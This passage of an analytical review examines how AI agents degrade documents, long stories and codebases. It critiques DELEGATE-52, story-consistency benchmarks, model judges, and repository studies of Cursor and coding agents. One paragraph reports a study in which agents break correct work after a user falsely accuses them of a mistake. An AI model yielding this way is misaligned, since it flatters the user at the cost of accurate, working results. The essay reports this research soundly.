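Repetition explains part of the slowdown. The environments have about seven edits each on average, so most documents went through some of the same edits again before the tenth round trip. To measure the effect, Laban and colleagues ran some documents through a single edit and its inverse ten times. GPT 5.4 kept 87.1 percent of those documents, compared with 66.9 percent when the edits varied. New kinds of edit evidently cause most of the losses, so ten different edits would probably have led to larger losses than the main experiment found. But repetition can't explain all of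 the slowdown, because the losses had already slowed by the fifth round trip, when few documents had gone through the same edit twice.

Differences between documents could explain much of the rest. Suppose that two-thirds of the documents never lose anything and the other third lose 17.1 percent of what remains in every round trip. On average, 94.3 percent then remains after one round trip, 79.7 percent after five and 71.8 percent after ten, which almost exactly matches GPT 5.4's results. The average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents have less left to lose, even though they keep decaying at the same rate. The critical failures are also consistent with this explanation. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9 percent of runs. Among runs with none in the first nine round trips, only about 4 percent had one in the tenth.

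The two groups are hypothetical, and the real documents surely vary more gradually. In this version the average could never fall below 66.7 percent, but GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7 percent in the longer experiment, so the sturdier documents must degrade too.

Errors could still snowball within individual documents. In the lowest-scoring round trips, about 8 percent of the edits had become impossible, which Laban and colleagues attribute to earlier errors removing the material those edits needed. To find out how common such effects are, researchers would have to give a model the same edit on a damaged and an undamaged copy of a document, as in the paired experiments on code.

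The evidence that the effect of document length compounds with the number of edits is also weaker than it sounds. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Laban and colleagues call this effect multiplicative, but the loss grew about fivefold, while a constant loss per round trip would have grown tenfold.

### The argument about tools

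Coding agents rarely rewrite a whole file to change one line, so the main experiment doesn't represent how they work. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated it with four GPT models in a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python. All four scored lower with the harness, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. The scores dropped even though the harness let the models skip distractor files, and they opened only about a fifth of them.

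On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user called simonw questioned the result, objecting that reading a file and writing it all back is the same risky process with an extra step. The harness had no command for replacing or inserting text. The user considered such a command essential and suspected that the results reflected the harness more than the models.

The models could have made such replacements by running Python, and GPT 5.4 used only code for 45 percent of its edits. GPT 4.1 did so for 10 percent, and having tools hurt it far more. That fits the objection, although GPT 5.4 is also a better model in other ways. In the same discussion, a developer of coding tools doubted that replacement commands make edits more accurate than full rewrites. Another user reported that Claude Code loses comments when it moves part of a function to another file, because the model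 has to retype what it moves. Many edits in DELEGATE-52 also involve moving text. Splitting a ledger, for example, moves every entry, so a command for changing one line would help little, but a cut-and-paste command might help a lot.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the researchers, partly accepts the criticism. It says the harness doesn't represent products built for particular kinds of work, which can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialised tools. It gives no measurements of such products. But some checks would clearly be easy. For example, a short program could confirm that the split ledger has the same entries and the same total as the original.

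*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter harness on documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Before an edit, one model turns the instruction into a contract and another reviews the contract. If the instruction is to change the title, the contract might allow at most two changed lines in one file and require the author's name and the section labels to remain. An ordinary program then rejects any edit that breaks the contract.

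The researchers planted faults during the edits to test whether the harness would stop them. In 180 runs with reviewed contracts, the harness let none through, and the models completed 84 percent of the tasks. With a plain replacement command, 132 faults got through and the models completed 26 percent of the tasks. When the models had to replace whole files, they completed under 5 percent. Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes, merged 176 of 180 edits without a conflict but let through 123 planted faults.

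These results show that a harness can stop some kinds of damage that a text-merging tool misses. They don't show how much damage it would prevent over 20 edits, because the experiment used small models, single local changes and faults the researchers chose. A contract also can't catch a wrong number in a line the model was supposed to change.

The effect of a harness may also vary between models. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how often agents damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. Grok-4.5's damage rate was 27 percent in the Claude Code harness and 43 percent in OpenCode. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 48 and 50 percent in all four harnesses tested.

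Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for models released after April 2026. GPT 4o, from November 2024, finished with 14.7 percent, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, finished with 71.5 percent. Newer models probably do better still, so the published results likely overstate current losses.

### What the Python result means for codebases

Python is the most relevant of the 52 fields here. Microsoft reports that the strong models lost less than 1 percent on average over 20 edits in Python, which is good evidence that they can repeatedly rewrite and rearrange a short program without garbling it. If an agent's codebase gets worse, careless copying of code the agent has already read is unlikely to be the main reason.

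But the test can't detect the kind of inconsistency that arose in the online shop. Suppose the model has to raise the discount threshold from 100 to 150 and then lower it to 100 again. If it changes `checkout.py` but overlooks `invoice.py` both times, the final program matches the original and the score is 100 percent, even though between the two edits customers would have received invoices that didn't match what they paid.

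A reversible edit therefore tests whether the model preserves the original content, but not whether it made the change everywhere it was needed or chose a design that makes the next change easy. An agent could add a feature by pasting the same code into five places, remove all five copies afterwards and get a perfect score. In a real project, a request is seldom followed by one to undo it, so the five copies would stay.

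The documents were also small. A Python file of a few thousand tokens fits easily into a prompt, and in the main experiment the model saw the whole file. An agent working on a large repository has to find the relevant files first, and many of the failures described in earlier sections began in that search.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much a model changes when it only needs to fix a bug, which a round trip doesn't measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which preserved documents best in DELEGATE-52, passed the tests on 86 percent of the tasks. But it changed more code than necessary and raised the code's complexity score by an average of 0.50. A more explicit prompt roughly halved the excess changes and cut the added complexity to 0.34, without lowering the pass rate.

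## Long stories that contradict themselves

Fiction is a useful test of whether a model can keep a long text consistent, because later pages must agree with nearly every fact already established and nothing outside the text flags a contradiction. A coding agent that gets a function's name wrong usually gets an error message, but a model that gives a character blue eyes in one chapter and green eyes ten chapters later gets no warning.

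Contradictions may also increase faster than a story's length, because each new fact could clash with any earlier one. A story that states 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs of facts, and one that states 200 contains 19,900. If every pair had the same small chance of clashing, doubling a story's length would roughly quadruple its contradictions and double the number per page. Testing this requires counting contradictions in very long texts, and researchers mostly use other language models to do the counting.

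### Counting contradictions

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Depending on the prompt, the model writes from a minimal premise, continues an opening, expands an outline, or fills in the middle between a beginning and an ending. The benchmark sorts contradictions into five categories (timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narrative style) and 19 subtypes, such as conflicting dates or a character who forgets a useful ability.

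The checker, another model called o4-mini, searches the story for suspicious passages in each category and compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it must quote both passages, give their positions and explain how they conflict, so a person can verify the report without rereading the story. In one story, Dorian has "blue eyes blazing with barely restrained fury", but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

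Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues divide by length:

consistency error density = contradictions found / (words / 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two contradictions has a density of 2.5. A model's score is the average over its stories. Suppose it writes five:

| Words | Contradictions | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1.7 |
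| 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average density is 1.43 contradictions per 10,000 words. Dividing the total of six contradictions by the total of 32,800 words gives 1.83 instead. Li and colleagues use this second method in their worked example, although it doesn't match their definition. The results differ mainly because the 800-word story, which has little room for a contradiction, counts as much as the longest story in the average.

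### What the checker found

The table shows seven of the systems they tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Density | Average words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
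| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues conclude that most models still struggle with consistency. But every system averaged less than one detected contradiction per story, and GPT-5 averaged about one per eleven stories. Either these stories were fairly consistent or the checker missed many contradictions.

Factual details and timelines were the two largest categories of error for 20 of the 21 systems in the main results. This ranking is probably accurate, because in a separate test the checker caught planted errors about characters and the story's world nearly as often as those of fact and time. It was much worse at detecting shifts in style, so the benchmark may undercount them.

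Li and colleagues also report that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story. Their averages support this only loosely. For six of the seven subtypes they list, the contradiction appears on average 34 to 49 percent of the way through, but contradictions spread evenly through a story would also average 50 percent. A better baseline places both conflicting statements at random, so that the earlier one averages 33 percent of the way through and the later one 67 percent. The actual averages for those six subtypes were about 22 and 40 percent, so the detected contradictions come earlier than chance predicts. This may be because stories state most of their facts near the start, or because the checker examines the opening more thoroughly.

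Another finding concerns the model's uncertainty as it writes. Before choosing each token, a model assigns probabilities to the candidates, and entropy measures how spread out these are:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 bits when one candidate is certain, 0.47 bits when two candidates are split 90–10, and 1 bit when they are split evenly. In two small Qwen3 models, passages with contradictions had an average entropy 12 and 19 percent higher than the whole text. Li and colleagues infer that the model "does not err unknowingly" and suggest using high entropy as a warning.

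That goes further than the evidence allows. Contradictions often involve names, numbers and colours, which are hard to predict even when the writer gets them right. To show that uncertainty signals an error, the researchers would have to compare the contradictory passages with correct statements of similar facts.

### Why a longer story can look cleaner

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write stories from 20 of the benchmark's prompts, at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Seven of the nine had a lower density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. It fell from 1.39 to 0.41 for Grok-4-Fast and from 0.97 to 0.37 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

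These densities are based on very few contradictions. They work out to about 9 in Grok-4-Fast's 20 short stories and 10 in its 20 long ones, and about 6 and 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The long stories were about four times as long as the short ones, but the checker reported only slightly more errors in them. The researchers point to the small sample, differences between models, and the way a few errors produce a lower density in a longer text. The checker may also stop after listing a few contradictions, however long the story is.

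Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found the same pattern in much longer stories. In stories by an early version of their writing system, a judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The density fell from 1.78 to 0.91 contradictions per 10,000 words, but this may not mean the longer stories were more consistent. Wan and Chen attribute the drop to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text.

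ConStory-Bench's released code makes the problem worse because it counts how many of the 19 error subtypes appear in a story, so ten characters changing their names counts as one error. The density measured this way fell by about two-thirds, from 1.47 to 0.50.

Wan and Chen correct for this by keeping the judged stretch the same size. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. The judge still reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. A birth date in chapter 38 that conflicts with chapter 2 can therefore count as an error, but conflicting dates in chapters 2 and 5 don't.

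The judge still has to recall facts from up to 90,000 words earlier. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in real stories, with the two statements in some pairs about 101,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected all 120 contradictions and categorized 119 correctly. A weaker judge's detection rate fell from 93 percent in the shorter stories to 53 percent in the longer ones. A good judge can evidently connect distant passages when it only has to report on a short section. But the planted statements were conspicuous, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's detection rate for subtle contradictions could be much lower.

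### A written record of the story

Wan and Chen used this measure to compare two ways of writing a long story one chapter at a time. In both, the model follows a fixed outline and doesn't automatically see the earlier chapters. The simpler method gives it a summary of the story so far, which the model rewrites after every chapter.

Their own system, NstAgent, replaces the summary with a structured record in three parts. The first describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The second lists past events that the outline doesn't mention, and the third lists unresolved plot threads, such as an unexplained clue.

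To write a chapter, the model reads the outline and the record, and it can search or reread earlier chapters. It then submits one update to the record that replaces the descriptions of characters who have changed, adds new events and promises, and deletes the promises it has kept. In a fantasy story, for example, the model recorded after one chapter that a magic stone must respond to other heroes. It removed this entry after the next chapter showed the stone doing so.

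The table shows the density of reported contradictions in the judged stretch. These figures count every report, including several of the same type.

| Model | Memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
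| GPT-5.6 Luna | Record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, the record lowered the density by 39 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Using the record left the cost about the same for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model whose costs Wan and Chen compared. At 10,000 words, the record made no clear difference for Luna, presumably because a summary can hold most of what matters in a short story.

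In the summary rows, the density of contradictions grew much more slowly than the amount of earlier text. The judge covers all of a 10,000-word story, where the average sentence has 5,000 words before it. In the last part of a 100,000-word story, the average sentence has about 95,000 words before it, 19 times as many, but the density of contradictions was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high. Most of that rise came between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Unless the judge misses many subtle long-range contradictions, the rate barely increases after that, even with a simple summary. The fixed outline may contribute to this by settling the main events in advance.

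*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly steady rate of contradiction in interactive stories, where a player's choice determines each new scene. Among six leading models' stories that contradicted themselves within 20 steps, 56.1 percent first did so after step 10, which is a good reason not to stop a test there. But if the risk were the same at every step, nearly half of the first contradictions would still come after step 10, so the risk can't have risen much.

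Details in the summaries can change as the model rewrites them. One of Luna's 100,000-word stories was about a tape that affects only people born after 1990, so birth dates mattered to the plot. Chapter 2 gave Daniel's birth date as March 14, 1994. After repeated rewriting, the summary gave October 17, and so did chapter 36. NstAgent's character descriptions are less likely to change in this way because the model updates them as separate entries instead of rewriting the whole story each time.

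A record can also preserve a mistake. In one horror story, NstAgent introduced Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter but later called him Bishop Haldane. The record stored the new name, and the rest of the story kept it. Luna could have searched the earlier text but almost never did. Both the record and rereading helped in a test at 20,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Removing the record raised the density from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8.

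ConWriter adds a check that might have caught the bishop's change of name. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. It then checks the draft, rewrites any sentences that break these requirements and updates its memory only if the scene passes. At 12,000 words, this halved the rate of contradictions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories, from about 16 in 20 stories to 8. In a comparison on five prompts, ConWriter used about eight times as many tokens as writing the story directly. It did not work reliably with GPT-5 at 6,000 words or more, because the model either left the reported errors in place or fixed them but missed the required length.

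A record seems to help less when the writer can already see the whole story. When Chen and colleagues added a structured memory to the full text of their interactive stories, the leading models' consistency score rose by only 0.3 points out of 100 (interval −1.3 to +2.0).

### How far to trust the judges

Li and colleagues tested ConStory-Bench's checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 55 percent of the errors, and 88 percent of its reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists found an average of 14 percent according to the paper's results table, or 17 percent according to its text.

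This doesn't show that the checker beats a careful reader. Each writer earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent under five minutes on each story, enough to read about 1,200 words at an ordinary pace.

Some of the contradictions Li and colleagues chose as examples are also doubtful. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later puts the time at "About six years". Both are true if the story takes place in 1996. In another, an opera house is a ruin in the narrator's present but full of life in what looks like a memory of an earlier night.

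Chen and colleagues' stricter definition should exclude such cases because it requires an earlier fact, a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time, and no explanation for the change. Under this definition, the majority verdict of their model judges agreed with human labels 85.7 percent of the time on 120 stories. This is the best evidence here that a model judge can detect contradictions reasonably well, though it comes from short interactive stories, not novels.

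Other studies also found false alarms. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), people reviewed plot holes that models had reported in stories assumed to have none, and accepted at most 23 percent of any model's reports. Wan and Chen's stronger judge still reported a contradiction of the expected type in 25 percent of the planted pairs that were consistent. It also counted each real planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average, so the densities Wan and Chen report overstate the number of separate mistakes.

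*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) found that models did not consistently rate coherent stories above incoherent ones, even though the models' internal activity distinguished the two. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), a broader test of LLM judges, concluded that judging long texts "remains highly challenging".

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote directly from minimal-premise prompts, its density was 1.3 at 12,000 words in the ConWriter study. In Wan and Chen's study it was 6.2 at about 10,000 words, even by the method that counts subtypes. The prompts and instructions differed somewhat, but the judge probably explains much of the gap. *MUSE* (2026) uses yet another judge for the same measure. Comparing methods scored by the same judge is safer because its errors affect all of them, although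 Wan and Chen note that a judge may favour stories written by models from its own family.

### What a test suite does differently

A good test gives the same result every time, and adding unrelated code doesn't make it miss a failure. Developers can rerun it after each change and see exactly when something broke. A judge guarantees none of this, but it can find conflicts that nobody thought to test for. For example, a judge that read both of the online shop's files might have found the two discount thresholds.

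Stories are an imperfect stand-in for codebases, however, because a model writing a story mostly adds new text and leaves the old text alone. NstAgent corrected an earlier passage or the current chapter at most 2.3 times per story on average. Stories therefore test whether a model remembers what it wrote, but not whether it can change a rule everywhere the rule appears, which the shop's agent failed to do.

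One inherited fault in code can also make many later tests fail, whereas a story can continue after a character's eyes change colour, and the next chapter may never mention them. Programmers can guard against inconsistency by defining the discount once and having every other file call that definition, but a novelist has to write out the colour of Dorian's eyes each time it comes up.

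## What happens to real repositories after agents arrive

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers set. In a real project, people decide what to give an agent, reject some of its changes and may clean up the code it writes. That could prevent much of the damage seen in benchmarks, unless agents produce code faster than people can maintain it. Researchers can check this in the public histories of open-source projects on GitHub.

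### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The simplest method is to compare code from before and after AI tools became popular. In *Coding on Copilot* (2024), GitClear used version histories to argue that AI assistants were putting downward pressure on code quality. Such comparisons, including GitClear's figures for duplicated code, can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same years, such as a different mix of projects or programmers. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells code-analysis tools.

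*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses a better method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers searched GitHub for the configuration files that Cursor users can save in a project, and treated the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. They found 806 repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors.

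Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same months. Suppose projects adopting Cursor went from an average of 200 warnings to 300, while similar projects without it went from 200 to 240. The adopters would presumably have reached 240 anyway, so the estimated effect is 60 extra warnings, or 25 percent more. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, the researchers fitted a model to all the months without Cursor and used it to predict how each adopter would have fared in later months if it hadn't adopted Cursor.

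The comparison would be misleading if the adopters had already been growing faster. To find similar projects, the researchers estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age and past activity, including monthly changes over the previous six months. They matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had a similar chance and used the same main programming language. Many non-adopters matched more than one adopter, so the comparison group contained 1,380 projects.

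Even then, the method assumes that the two groups would have kept changing in parallel if nobody had adopted Cursor. No test can confirm this, but the groups' trends did not detectably differ in the months before adoption.

### After projects adopted Cursor

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain had disappeared after two months. Over all the months after adoption, they added an average of 28.6 percent more lines, but the number of commits did not clearly change.

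He et al. found lasting effects on quality, which they measured with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. The number of warnings about possible bugs, security problems and poor style rose by 30.3 percent, and total cognitive complexity (how hard the code is to follow) rose by 41.6 percent. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 18 to 44 percent for warnings and 27 to 57 percent for complexity.

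The share of duplicated lines rose by 7 percent, which could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a fall of 2 percent to a rise of 17 percent. The lack of a clear rise is limited evidence against copying, because a codebase that grows while its share stays the same contains more duplicated lines. SonarQube also usually ignores copies shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would miss the online shop's second discount rule.

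### Worse code or just more of it

Warnings and complexity, unlike duplication, are totals for the whole codebase, so they normally increase as a project grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. To separate growth from worsening quality, the researchers fitted a second model that predicts each month's total from the previous month's total, the size of the codebase, the lines just added and whether the project had adopted Cursor.

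The size of the codebase mattered most. A codebase with 10 percent more lines had about 8 percent more warnings and complexity. After adjusting for size, the researchers found that Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9 percent higher. They conclude that Cursor mostly speeds up the usual accumulation of problems, and that code written with it is also somewhat more complex.

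Growth probably explains much of the increase in complexity, but the exact share is uncertain. The second model takes the previous month's complexity as given, so a lasting effect could build up beyond 9 percent. That means the 9 percent isn't simply what remains of the 41.6 percent after subtracting growth. The two results are also hard to reconcile, because the paper lists lines of code among the first model's controls. If that model had fully removed the effect of size, growth couldn't explain the increases it found. The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25 percent, which matches neither result.

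### Do warnings and complexity slow later work?

The researchers also used the second type of model to test whether poor code quality slows a project. A busy month can affect both code quality and the amount of later work, so they used warnings and complexity from earlier months to help isolate the effect of quality. With everything else in the model held constant, more warnings or complexity led to fewer lines added the following month.

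The paper overstates the size of this effect. It says that doubling complexity reduces the lines added by 64.5 percent, and that doubling warnings reduces them by 50.3 percent. But the published coefficient for complexity is −0.718, which means that doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by

2^(−0.718) = 0.61

Doubling complexity gives a fall of 39 percent. The paper's figure of 64.5 percent matches the gain from halving complexity (2^0.718 = 1.645). The same correction reduces the effect of doubling warnings from 50.3 to 33 percent.

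By this formula, a 41.6 percent rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22 percent. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to rise to more than four times its original level to cancel the gain. Worsening code therefore can't explain why the burst of activity ended so soon, as the researchers acknowledge. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

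Projects still produced more code than expected in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration files, which supports this explanation. But somebody has to be working on a project to edit those files, so this comparison leaves out idle months. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, because a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

### How far the Cursor result reaches

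A configuration file shows only that somebody set up Cursor. Everyone on the project may have used it daily, or one person may have tried it for an afternoon. The comparison projects may also have used Cursor without saving such a file, or used other AI tools. The results therefore measure the effect of visibly adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

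Some of the checks make the findings more credible. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80 percent of the commits. They were weaker but still present when the analysis included only months with at least ten commits, and they persisted when it separated projects with signs of using other AI tools.

Matching can't account for a team's plans, however. A developer may install Cursor because work is about to start on a large new feature, which would have added code and complexity anyway. The test of earlier trends wouldn't detect this if the work began in the same month that the developer adopted Cursor.

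The tools were also much weaker than today's. Cursor introduced its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, so many of the projects adopted Cursor when the agent was absent or optional. Limiting the analysis to projects that adopted it before or after these dates did not change the main results. But the data end in August 2025, so we can learn little from them about agents that can work for hours without supervision.

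### Projects that accepted agents' pull requests

The same group soon repeated the study with more autonomous agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026). They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent such as Codex, Devin or Claude Code. Most of these projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. They analysed 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor separately from 117 that had already used one.

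The table compares the average effects in the two studies, in percent. Brackets mark estimates that chance could explain.

| Outcome | Cursor | Agents as first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | (+3) | +36 | (+3) |
| Lines added | +29 | +77 | (−6) |
| Warnings | +30 | +18 | (+19) |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7) | (+8) | (−1) |
| Total complexity | +42 | +35 | +43 |

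Complexity rose in every group, whether or not the project produced more code. Where agents were the first AI tool, projects were still adding more lines than expected six months later. In the third group, complexity rose by 43 percent with no measurable gain in output, so extra output can't easily explain the increase.

But that group's complexity was already higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues call the differences before adoption "concerning". The group also had only 73 matched projects for comparison.

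The selection criteria may also have exaggerated the effects. To be included, an adopter needed at least ten pull requests by agents, so it had to stay active after adoption. The matched projects had no such requirement and could become inactive. Inactive projects add no code or complexity, so this difference would make agents appear to increase both. It may also help explain why the gains lasted longer than they did with Cursor.

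*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) later divided the projects by whether their repositories contained instructions for AI tools. Among projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53 percent without instructions and 27 percent with them. Based on the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. Teams that write instructions may also be more careful in other ways, and some may have added the instructions only after agents arrived.

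In their analysis, the share of duplicated lines rose by 15 percent in projects without instructions and 14 percent in projects with them, both statistically significant increases. The original analysis treated almost exactly the same projects as one group and found a rise of only 8 percent. Two groups that rose by 14 and 15 percent can't average 8, so some unreported detail of the analysis probably changed, and we should be cautious about either result.

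### A study that found no architectural decline

Functions can become more complicated without the overall design getting worse. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examines the connections between parts of Java programs. It uses difference-in-differences to compare 74 projects that showed signs of using AI agents with 77 matched projects, from six months before adoption to six months after.

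They counted four kinds of architectural problem. The most common by far was the cyclic dependency, in which parts of a program depend on each other in a loop, so a programmer can't easily change one without considering the rest. The other kinds were oversized components, hubs connected to too many other parts, and components that depend on others more likely to change than they are.

The number of these problems rose by only 1.1 percent (interval −8 to +11) while the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent, so problems per thousand lines fell by 6.7 percent. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, since the agents hadn't removed any problems and the projects had only gained more lines. The same caution applies to any measure of faults per line when a tool makes people write more code.

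They also infer from the Cursor study that warnings per line increased, because warnings rose by 30 percent and code by 28.6 percent. But the 28.6 percent is the increase in lines added per month, not in the total size of the codebase, so the two figures can't be compared this way.

Still, their own result is good evidence that agents don't quickly ruin the structure of an established program. It doesn't contradict the rise in complexity, because a function can become harder to follow without creating a new dependency between components. The study covers only six months after adoption, so it can't rule out slower decay. The analysis tool also failed on 24 projects, often for lack of memory, so they were left out. These were concentrated among the largest projects.

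### What becomes of the faults agents add

Studies of whole projects can't show which lines an agent wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced code from 302,579 individual commits that listed an AI tool as an author or co-author, drawn from 6,299 repositories. They ran automatic checks on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version of the project.

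About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Most concerned style or maintainability, such as unused variables, and only 6 percent were likely errors in behaviour. In a manually checked sample, about 86 percent of the reported issues were real.

Some of the errors look plausible locally but are inconsistent with the rest of the code. In `librealsense`, Intel's software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant, which is normally good practice. But it never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the mistake about three weeks later.

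Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7 percent were still present in the latest version. The share was similar for older and newer issues, at 22.8 percent of those more than nine months old and 21.3 percent of those less than three months old. If developers fixed issues at a steady rate, fewer of the older ones should have remained, so developers may fix most issues quickly or not at all.

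The method may also make quick fixes look more common than they are. The researchers collected commits from every branch of a repository, including branches that may never have been merged. An issue on an unmerged branch would be missing from the latest version even though nobody fixed it, as would an issue in a file that somebody deleted or completely rewrote.

The AI-authored commits also fixed 439,817 maintainability issues, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they added more errors in behaviour than they removed, and introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The counting favoured fixes, because a new issue counted only if it was on a line the commit had changed, while an old one counted as fixed whenever it disappeared.

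The study doesn't compare AI-written code with human-written code, because the researchers couldn't be sure that unlabelled commits were free of AI. The 22.7 percent therefore shows that faults from AI-written code often remain in projects, but not that they last longer than faults people introduce.

The same limitation applies to *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), which examined 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and Python projects accepted. It reports that about 16 percent of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Larger changes had more issues, and adjusting for size removed most of the differences between agents. One change by Cursor accounted for 233 of the 1,190 issues.

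The most common problem was the same string repeated in several places. Serious bugs were much rarer, with 48 in total. Almost half were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, another inconsistency between parts of the code.

### Comparing agents' changes with human ones

The most direct evidence that agents repeat existing code comes from *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary clone detectors often miss functions that do the same job but are written differently. To find these, the researchers used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared every new function with those already in the project. They scored each pull request by its highest similarity, so one near-copy was enough for a high score.

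Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often write code again instead of reusing it. In their comparison, agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and human ones 0.153, but the comparison covers only one project, `crewAI`. Their conclusion fits the growth in duplicated code that Orlanski and colleagues found in SlopCodeBench.

The scoring could also explain the difference, because a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to include one that resembles existing code. Both averages are low for a measure that picks the closest match in a whole project, which suggests that many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If human developers made more of these pull requests, they would appear to repeat less code even if their new functions were as similar to existing code as the agents' were. Comparing individual functions, or pull requests of the same size, would help test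 this explanation.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found little sign that agents' code needs more upkeep than human code. The study compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 4,027 by humans, from December 2024 to July 2025. For each merged pull request, it counted the commits made to the most-changed file over the next 90 days and divided them by the number of lines in the original change. Code from each of the five agents needed no more follow-up commits per changed line than code from human developers.

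Claude Code did best on this measure, but its typical pull request was about nine times as long as a human one, so dividing by length gave it an advantage. The raw counts, which are more informative, were lower than the human level for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and slightly higher for Codex.

The study also looked for reversals, in which somebody undoes a change. Reversals followed 6.1 percent of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5 percent of Devin's and 11.5 percent of the human ones. The other three agents had rates close to the human one. These figures don't necessarily measure how often people rejected the original change, because the study counted any commit to the same file whose message indicated a reversal.

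The reversal rates also compare pull requests from different sets of repositories. The analysis of reversals used more than 23,000 merged pull requests by agents, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones. Codex's low rate could partly reflect the projects where people used it or the tasks they gave it.

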